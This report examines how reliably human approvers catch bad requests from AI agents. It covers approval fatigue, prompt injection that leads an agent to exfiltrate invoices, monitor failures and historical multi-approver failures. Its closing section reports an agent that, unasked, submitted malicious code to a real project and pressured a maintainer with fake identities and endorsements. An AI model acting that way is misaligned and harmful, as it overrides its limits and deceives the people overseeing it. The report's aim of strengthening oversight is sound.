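Similar averages across groups don't establish that three approvers will be wrong together, though they may well be. Suppose that the treasurer and the finance director each approve 48 of 100 bad requests after talking to the agent. If they approve the same 48, the second signature stops none of them. If their errors are independent, they both approve about 23. If they approve different requests, every bad payment is stopped. The average is 48 per cent in all three cases, so finding that figure in every age group and political party wouldn't show how often approvers make the same mistakes.

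It matters whether the same requests persuade both approvers, and the experiments offer some hints about this. The AI's lead over human persuaders varied by subject, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy issues. The students in the wrong-adviser experiments were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. If approvers tend to be unsure about the same requests, they will often err together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

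Suppose, roughly in line with the results for students who got no feedback, that an agent persuades an approver to approve 90 per cent of the bad requests she is unsure about and 40 per cent of the rest, and that she is unsure about half. If two approvers are unsure about the same half, 48.5 per cent of bad requests get both approvals. If each is unsure about the half that the other is sure about, 36 per cent do. Choosing approvers with different knowledge helps, but less than a company might hope, because in this example the agent still persuades approvers 40 per cent of the time when they are sure.

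An agent that talks to each approver separately may weaken the benefit of diversity further. When all the approvers see the same forged invoice, an engineer may spot what a treasurer misses, but an agent can adapt a conversation to each of them. One possible reason that making many claims is persuasive is that at least one is more likely to appeal to the particular person, though Hackenburg and colleagues could not confirm this. If so, an agent could win over the treasurer with one argument and the engineer with another. Letting approvers see what the agent told their colleagues would help with this too.

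### How approvers differ from these participants

The participants in these experiments were students and people paid to take part online. They had no training in resisting persuasion, no duty to refuse anything, and little or nothing to lose by being wrong. An approver who releases $20 million to a fraudster may lose her job, and many approvers have seen attempted frauds before, so there is good reason to expect approvers to be harder to persuade.

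An approver can also check the agent's claims. The treasurer can telephone the supplier, and the agent's eloquence will not change the account number she hears. Checking was harder in the experiments. Whether Britain should adopt a policy is partly a matter of opinion, and the funds and supplements in the Google DeepMind experiments did not exist, so participants could not research them independently. The wrong-adviser experiments excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. The experiments are therefore most relevant to an approver who decides from the conversation alone.

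Knowledge gave participants some protection, but not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew relatively less. Students who were correct were harder to persuade the more confident they were, though the AI still persuaded many of them. Ten years' experience in accounts is different from knowing something about a policy, so professionals may be more or less resistant than these participants.

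Other differences could make approvers easier to persuade. The participants usually had one question to consider, while an approver may have a queue of requests and a supplier waiting to be paid. She also works for an organisation that installed the agent and may expect her to use it. The persuasion experiments can't show which of these influences is stronger. Studies of people who approve AI agents' commands are closer to her job, but they also mostly test one person at a time.

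### The missing experiment

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment in which one AI system tried to persuade several human approvers of the same request. The search did not cover journals or news reports, so one may exist. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

The closest studies tested different situations. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reverses the arrangement, with up to five AI adversaries trying to mislead a single AI decision-maker. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) studies groups of people deliberating with help from an AI system, but the AI was told not to argue for or against the policy they were discussing.

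A direct test would not need to be very large. Researchers could recruit 200 groups of three people who approve payments for a living, give each group one of a varied set of bad requests, and have an AI agent try to persuade each person separately to approve it. If each approver wrongly approved half the time, all three would approve in about 25 groups with independent errors and about 100 with identical errors. That difference would be easy to detect. The researchers could then repeat the test with a limit on the agent's words, or with a separate evidence source for each approver, and see which change reduced the number of joint failures.

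## Experiments on people who approve the actions of AI agents

Many programmers now work with AI agents that ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Researchers have begun to measure how often the person who answers would stop a dangerous action. Unlike a request to approve a $20 million payment, these requests are mostly frequent and quick to answer, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. But the person answering has the same job as the company's approvers, approving or refusing what an agent asks to do.

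### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest of these studies comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose product Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

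Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones closely. But fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83 per cent of them even early on. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

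A treasurer would probably do better than the testers. They had no code of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about dangerous commands, whereas a treasurer knows that stopping bad payments is her job. Each tester decided alone, so the study can't show how often several approvers would miss the same command.

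Anthropic had a commercial interest in the study's result, which it used to support replacing most of its product's permission requests with an automated checker called auto mode. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands and became the default for many customers in August 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the checker still missed 11 per cent, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the checker stops attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

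In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the figure doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Some of them probably just prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger. It does suggest that the same people engage more with a plan than with each of its many small steps, and a request to pay $20 million is more like a plan.

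A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

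### Weak layers and dependent layers

Suppose the company's three approvers were no better than Anthropic's testers, and each approved 86.4 per cent of bad requests. If their errors were completely independent, all three would approve

0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.645,

or about 64 per cent of the bad requests. The company would need 16 such approvers to do as well as one person who misses a tenth.

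In the earlier calculations, approvers missed only 10 per cent of bad requests, and the main danger was that they would make the same mistakes as each other. The table shows that weak approvers are a separate problem with a different solution.

| Each approver wrongly approves | All three approve, if errors are independent | All three approve, if they always make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
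| 86.4% of bad requests | 64.5% | 86.4% |
| 10% of bad requests | 0.1% | 10% |

Making the weak approvers independent would prevent only a quarter of their joint failures. Three good approvers who always made the same mistakes would do far better than three weak ones who never influenced each other. Once each approver is competent, independence can reduce joint failures a hundredfold. A company whose approvers miss most planted bad requests should therefore improve their detection before giving them separate evidence. Separate evidence may, however, improve both detection and independence if it makes a forgery easier to see.

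Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check on whether people and machines miss the same dangerous commands. The automated checker let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If a command had needed approval from both, 110 would have gone ahead, only six fewer than with the checker alone. About 100 would have gone ahead if their errors had been independent. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the checker caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed, although they never saw its verdicts. The likely reason, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that some dangerous commands are harder for both people and the checker to recognise.

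### Asking less often

If approvers tire, an agent that asks about fewer actions may be safer than one that asks about everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has clicked "approve" 300 times and is ready to click it again. It treats reviewers' attention as limited, so a company has to reserve it for the riskiest actions.

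The decline from 17 to 5 per cent shows how the trade-off might work. Suppose a filter removes enough harmless requests to return a tired approver to her early performance, but also lets some dangerous actions run without her approval. She will still stop more dangerous actions overall if the filter sends her at least 30 per cent of them, because 0.3 × 17 is slightly more than 5. With or without the filter, she stops very few, so a filter would be a poor substitute for an approver who reads the request.

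*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, which can vary with the level of risk. If reviewers fall behind, the organisation should add reviewers or pause the less important agents.

Another way to ask people for approval less often is to let them decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

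One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. Members of the third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the agent could always do it, do it only after asking, or never do it.

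About 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went ahead among the rule-writers, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided every action and 46 per cent among those helped by the automated reviewer. The adjusted gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided every action was 20.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points. The gap between the rule-writers and those helped by the automated reviewer was less certain.

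The rules rarely settled in advance whether the agent could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose it.

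Yan could not establish why people who had written rules approved more. Those who chose "never" did not see the requests they had blocked, so the people who did answer those requests were more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference, because 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose to be asked about spending, and 61 per cent of those 31 bought the lounge pass, compared with 32 per cent of people who decided every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful.

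The experiment has other weaknesses. Some rule-writers joined after the random assignment had ended, although leaving them out gave a similar result. Unrequested actions also aren't always bad, and some people may have welcomed the agent's offer to buy travel insurance. But participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company can't use its approvers' sense of control to judge how well protected it is.

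With a rule such as "ask the treasurer before paying a new account", nothing is decided until she answers. The company could instead decide in advance, when nobody is waiting for the money, that the software must hold any payment to a new account until someone has telephoned the supplier.

### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was visible, but an agent that an attacker has compromised may present a harmful result as ordinary work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when this happens. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, while an attack on the agent distorted its work. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

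| Warning that participants saw | Noticed anything unusual | Correctly described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% | Not given in the text |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it, yet three-quarters still reported nothing unusual. The alert worked best when checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed a problem from 10 to 50 per cent in a web-search task, but only from 8 to 15 per cent in a travel-booking task that required a more detailed comparison. An alert that a payment looks suspicious may therefore achieve little unless it also gives the treasurer something quick to check, such as the supplier's telephone number from the original contract.

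Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected. An approver might read "security checks enabled" at the top of a payment request in the same way.

People were poor judges of their own ability. Before the tasks, three-quarters felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident people noticed about as many attacks as the others (8 and 9 per cent). In the medical task, which people rated the most serious, they noticed 7.3 per cent of attacks. Technical experts noticed 6.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for other people with the notice at the start, but this difference could easily be chance.

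The exact rates deserve less weight than the general pattern. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also count 85 of the 303 participants as having noticed an attack, perhaps because each person faced three. The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they refused to approve the action, and a treasurer who senses something odd may still sign. However, a treasurer whose job is to look for fraud would probably notice more than someone whose job was to book a trip.

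### What the approver can see

An approver can't refuse a bad request if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much approvers benefit from better information. In one example, which is close to the company's own work, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent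 made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
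| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen added no new facts but connected the existing ones in one statement, which told the approver that the attachment came from individual invoices and would now go to the auditor. After adjustment, connecting the facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people using each screen, the experiment can't show whether connecting the facts helped.

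If three approvers erred independently, moving from the plainest screen to the best would reduce the share of unsafe requests that all three approve from about 17 to 1.4 per cent. But some errors were concentrated in violations that depended on a link across several steps, and people using either of the last two screens approved 7 out of 30 of these. Three approvers reading the same statement would therefore probably miss many of the same cases.

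The statement could also be wrong. It would come from monitoring software that tracks each file's origin, and in a separate test this software missed 13 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so nobody yet knows whether people would catch a mistaken one. All the approvers would see the same mistake, as they would with an error on a trusted display.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect how often they were right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt sure of its work while missing hidden defects. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. In the company, checking that an invoice adds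 up is a general check that would not expose a forged account number.

Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they review agents' work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own employer. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut they took was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If three approvers all rely on the same test results, a gap in the tests misleads all three. The interviews don't measure how often this shortcut fails.

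### When AI helps the approvers check

A company whose approvers miss problems may be tempted to give them an AI assistant. This could help each approver catch more problems but make the group less reliable, if the approvers all repeat the assistant's mistakes.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Three people answered each question separately, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and one of the AI models was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The groups and the model were often right about different questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever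 either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, an AI model offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, a model divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the groups' mistakes became more similar to the AI's.

| | Without help | With suggested answers | With the question divided into parts |
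|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, correct | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI model got wrong, correct | About 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans, correctly identified | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With suggested answers, the groups wrongly approved 18.8 per cent of the unsafe plans, compared with 10.3 per cent without help, but they wrongly refused fewer safe plans.

Showing people several options didn't make them choose more independently. On a set of questions about deception, people picked from a list of answers that didn't reveal which one the AI preferred. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. Dividing the question into parts also left people less to do than intended. On questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed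 its work.

These results suggest that an AI assistant can become a shared cause of error, but they don't prove it. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the AI's help, so other differences may have contributed. They also compared each group's answer with the AI's, and did not report how closely the three people's individual errors came to match. Still, people who adopt the same adviser's mistakes will tend to make more of the same mistakes as each other.

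The dependence would be worst if the assistant came from the same AI model as the agent requesting the payment. Even different models tend to make mistakes in the same cases. In the same study, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. An unaided person is therefore a more independent check on the agent than a second AI model, and the company loses some of that independence by having the assistant advise her.

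Approvers could keep more of their independence if each recorded a decision before seeing the AI's opinion, or if the assistant fetched evidence without giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues propose testing both, and cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence but not its conclusion. For example, the assistant could find the original supplier contract and leave the treasurer to compare the account numbers.

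An automated checker can also work alongside the approvers without advising them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The checker did worse when the designers also showed it those explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions. This supports Kodathala and colleagues' view that the agent's explanation should stay out of the decisive part of an approval, at least when a machine decides.

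The checker was fallible too, missing 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases, it usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes but did not mention overwriting the record of earlier versions. A human approver who remembers the same vague instruction might make the same mistake.

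### What rare approvals may inherit

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business's customers depend on, rather than rely only on its automated checker. Anthropic's study therefore doesn't imply that the company should stop asking people to approve $20 million payments.

The people giving those approvals should largely avoid the fatigue of handling a long run of requests. The finance director may see one such payment a month, and she can spend an hour on it. She would be held responsible for a mistake, and she knows what to look for. The unaided groups in Shi and colleagues' study were asked to judge whether plans were unsafe, and they caught nearly 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. The task and the people differed from Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests that people use much less of their ability when they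 approve requests while trying to finish other work than when they are asked to judge them.

Rarity may bring back part of the problem in another form, because nearly all of the payments she sees will be genuine.

| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| *When a Permitted Action*, with the plainest screen | Half | 55% |
| *When a Permitted Action*, with the best screen | Half | 24% |
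| Yan, where people decided every action | 7 in 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 86% |

People approved by far the most bad requests in the study where those requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but the researchers who ran the approval-screen experiment expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. A finance director who has approved 40 genuine payments over three years may expect the next one to be genuine too. She also has little practice refusing, and may never learn that she missed a bad request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known bad requests in among the real ones, partly to keep reviewers' skills up. This matters most for reviewers who would otherwise rarely see a bad request.

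Even when the stakes are high, a screen that leaves out the decisive fact can mislead approvers, and so can an assistant that gives all three the same wrong answer. More time helps only if the approvers use it to find evidence that isn't in the request.

A rare approval can also depend on earlier routine ones. In the forged-email fraud, the agent changed the supplier's bank details a month before it asked for the $20 million. If the company required a person's approval for that change, the request probably reached a clerk as one of dozens of small updates, with no payment attached to make it seem important. The company should therefore treat a change of bank details as a high-consequence action, even though no money moves at the time.

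## Cases in which several approvers were misled, and cases in which one refused

Few experiments have tested approvers on a decision as serious as a $20 million payment. But such decisions have gone wrong in real organisations, and official inquiries or the organisations themselves have sometimes explained how. These accounts show who had to approve, what the approvers had in common, who could have refused, and what changed afterwards.

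### Nuclear missiles that nobody checked

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, carrying six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know about. The Air Force had meant to move 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon (a mounting rack) under each wing, but the six under the left wing still had their warheads.

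The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that four groups in turn had to verify what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. Any of them could have stopped the flight.

All four were working from the same outdated documents. The maintenance squadron had replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry date. It recorded the change in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used for their daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared that pylon for the flight.

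The crews could have found the error without better documents, because the procedure required them to inspect the missiles. The first crew should have spent about 45 minutes on this inspection before anyone began other work, but the towing crew was already attaching its vehicle to save time. On the aircraft, the navigator checked the missiles under the right wing, which had no warheads, but not those under the left, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's news service.

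The Defense Science Board's explanation was that the crews believed no nuclear weapons were involved, though each crew may also have trusted the one before it. The Board also found that crews were confused about the rules. Some did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

The safeguards had weakened over several years. The Air Force had stopped having crews sign for bomber weapons by serial number each time the weapons changed hands, but it kept this practice for the warheads of land-based missiles, which regularly leave the base. At Minot, a single sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones that marked missiles without warheads. Inspectors noticed none of this, partly because an inspection might involve preparing only one aircraft.

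The missiles sat at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone discovered the mistake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. A towing crew there then followed the procedure and found the warheads. The check worked when someone did it, but the four layers of checks at Minot were mostly not carried out.

The Air Force relieved several commanders and added instructions to correct the specific faults. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring the signed handovers, storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in separate buildings, and making inspections cover every task. It also warned that better procedures alone could not prevent another such incident, because the armed forces had paid less and less attention to nuclear work since the Cold War ended.

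A company could copy the signed handover by having each approver write down the account number she found in the supplier's contract.

### A fingerprint match that several examiners confirmed

The fingerprint examiners in the Brandon Mayfield case examined the evidence and still agreed on the wrong answer. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched its database. An FBI examiner matched the print to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had served in the US military. Other senior examiners confirmed the match.

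The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for 14 days. During that time, an examiner appointed by the court at the defence's request also concluded that the print was his. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI examined Daoud's prints, withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield and his family, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

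The examiners all compared the same two prints, and the FBI's verifiers knew what the first examiner had decided. The experiments on blind verification suggest that knowing this made the verifiers less likely to disagree. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two prints were alike.

The database search made that likeness more probable. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), in a passage that Forensic Resources reproduces, warned that the database was large enough and the search program powerful enough to find a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. Suppose one person in ten million has a print close enough to deceive an examiner. Police who already have a suspect for other reasons will almost never meet this problem, but a search of 40 million people would find about four such prints and put them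 at the top of the list. The search therefore selects the cases in which examiners are most likely to make the same mistake.

The examiners also made avoidable mistakes. The Inspector General found that they had overlooked "important differences" between the prints (Los Angeles Times, *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work*, 2006). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also reported that a panel of outside experts reviewing the case for the FBI listed the failure to follow the examination and verification steps properly among the primary causes.

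Any of the verifiers could have refused to confirm the match. The Spanish police in effect did so when they told the FBI in April, more than three weeks before Mayfield's arrest, that their own comparison was negative. But they had no veto, and the FBI laboratory stood by its conclusion. Mayfield was a convert to Islam who had represented a defendant in a terrorism case. According to a press report reposted by Islamophobia Watch, the Inspector General concluded that his religion contributed to the FBI's reluctance to re-examine the mistake, though it was not the sole or primary cause of it.

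The FBI laboratory later adopted blind verification for some cases. This removes the influence of the first examiner's answer, but the verifier still sees the same lookalike print. The court's examiner, whose role was to test the FBI's conclusion for the defence, made the same mistake.

### Several signatures from one display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its funds in an account that released money only when several people signed, three or more according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a scheduled transfer between two of Bybit's own accounts, but their approval gave thieves control of the account they were signing for. Bybit (2025) reported the same day that it had lost more than 400,000 units of the currency ether and a related token, worth over $1.5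 billion.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's co-founder and chief executive, wrote within hours of the theft that all the signers had seen the same display, which showed the correct address, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). CryptoRank reported that Zhou also approved the transaction, so the company's most senior person was deceived along with the other signers.

The display came from Safe, an outside supplier. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit relied on Safe's software for transfers that needed several signatures. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), an interim investigation for Bybit found that attackers appeared to have compromised a Safe developer's computer. Bybit's signers had no control over that computer and probably no reason to think about it.

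The signers were different people, their signatures were valid, and nobody had to steal a key or bribe an employee. But the signers shared a display, which violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, and ten signers using it would have been no safer than three.

Each signer could have refused but saw nothing on the screen to justify refusing. The evidence of the theft was that the instruction they were signing differed from the one displayed. To see the difference, a signer would have needed a second program, from a different supplier, to translate the instruction into plain language, and one signer with such a program could have protected the whole account.

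Safe reset parts of its systems and strengthened its security after the theft. CryptoRank quotes Safe's conclusion that signing is currently the last line of defence, and that software has to make transactions easier for signers to manage securely.

### A meeting with one real participant

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, authorised payments of about HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a video meeting with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. Police told the news agency AFP that the money had left in 15 transfers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

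The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, the security secretary's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes one person in this case who attended the meeting and gave the authorisation. The police believed that the meeting was a recording, with no real interaction between that person and the fraudster. The case is sometimes described instead as a group of people being fooled, and an early newspaper report, Kong's *'Everyone looked real'*, refers to "employees" in the plural.

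This was therefore a failure by one approver who thought several other people supported the payments, not a joint failure of several approvers. According to Dezeen, which cites CNN, the employee was suspicious at first but felt reassured after seeing people who looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. The presence of real colleagues would have been good evidence, but the same fraudster produced every face, so four imitations were no better evidence than one.

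The employee could have refused before any of the payments. A second approver who had not attended the meeting could also have refused, if the company required one. Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, and the government did not say in its answer whether anyone else had to approve the payments. The employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, which would have worked just as well before sending any money.

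Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems, according to Building Design's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong*. Stronger passwords or better network protection would not necessarily have helped, because the fraudster only needed to persuade someone who already had authority to pay. The Hong Kong police now advise people who receive such a request on a video call to confirm it by telephone, ask questions that test the caller's identity, or ask the caller to turn their head. The telephone call will probably remain effective the longest as imitations improve, because it uses a different channel from the video call.

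Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later discussed the lessons with the World Economic Forum (2025). Published accounts give little detail about how the firm's payment approvals changed.

### The officer who may have stopped a nuclear torpedo

The most famous refusal by a single approver happened on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo, two wanted to fire, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, an American research institute, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

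American ships' logs confirm that US forces tracked B-59 and that it surfaced on the evening of 27 October 1962. Soviet planning records show that each submarine in the group was to carry one nuclear torpedo. B-59 did not fire its torpedo, but all the evidence of how close it came is from accounts that former Soviet officers gave more than 30 years later, and those accounts differ.

Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) includes the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that they would sink the American ships even if they died doing it. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In this version, the danger came before the submarine surfaced.

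In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, American aircraft were flying low over the submarine with searchlights and firing their guns, and Savitsky thought that war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

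Ketov was not aboard B-59. Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, who were, also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but neither they nor Orlov witnessed the exchange in the conning tower. Savitsky died without leaving a public account.

Arkhipov described the incident in a talk in Moscow in 1997. In the translation, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he objected to the way the press had told the story. He confirmed that the American aircraft had shocked and blinded the captain, but said only that the captain could have dived by instinct and then used his weapons. He said nothing about his own part, except that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft were not firing at the submarine. The National Security Archive thinks he was trying to avoid the subject.

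The rule that all three officers had to agree is less certain than the captain's outburst. Peace News, a campaigning newspaper, states the rule as fact. The National Security Archive's account doesn't mention it, and its summary of Arkhipov's talk says that in war the commander was certainly authorised to use his weapons. Arkhipov may have had a formal veto, or he may just have been a senior officer the captain trusted. He was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade, so Savitsky had a colleague aboard with unusual authority.

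If Ketov was right, Arkhipov mattered because he saw something Savitsky had missed. Both men were on the same submarine under the same pressure, but Arkhipov stayed outside long enough to read the signals, and a blocked stairway gave him time to speak. The B-59 incident is better evidence that a calm second person can prevent a disaster than that a unanimity rule prevented this one, and Savitsky might have changed his mind anyway.

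It is unclear whether the Soviet navy changed anything as a result. The commanders did not mention the incident in their draft report of December 1962, and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. The Russian records of the operation were still secret when the National Security Archive published its account in 2022.

### A maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

A much better documented refusal came in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without being asked to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

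In the most serious case, an agent submitted a change containing malicious code to an open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the change before it could become part of the project. According to The Record, the maintainers had no connection to the test, so they had no warning that an AI system might target them.

The agent researched the maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve. The Record reports that the agent also posted endorsements from accounts it controlled. The apparent supporters all had a single source, as in Hong Kong, but the maintainer refused to approve.

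The maintainer had an advantage over the Hong Kong employee because the maintainer could inspect what needed approval. Someone who doubts a proposed change can read the code and ignore every endorsement. A member of the public did something similar by opening the suspicious code in an isolated environment.

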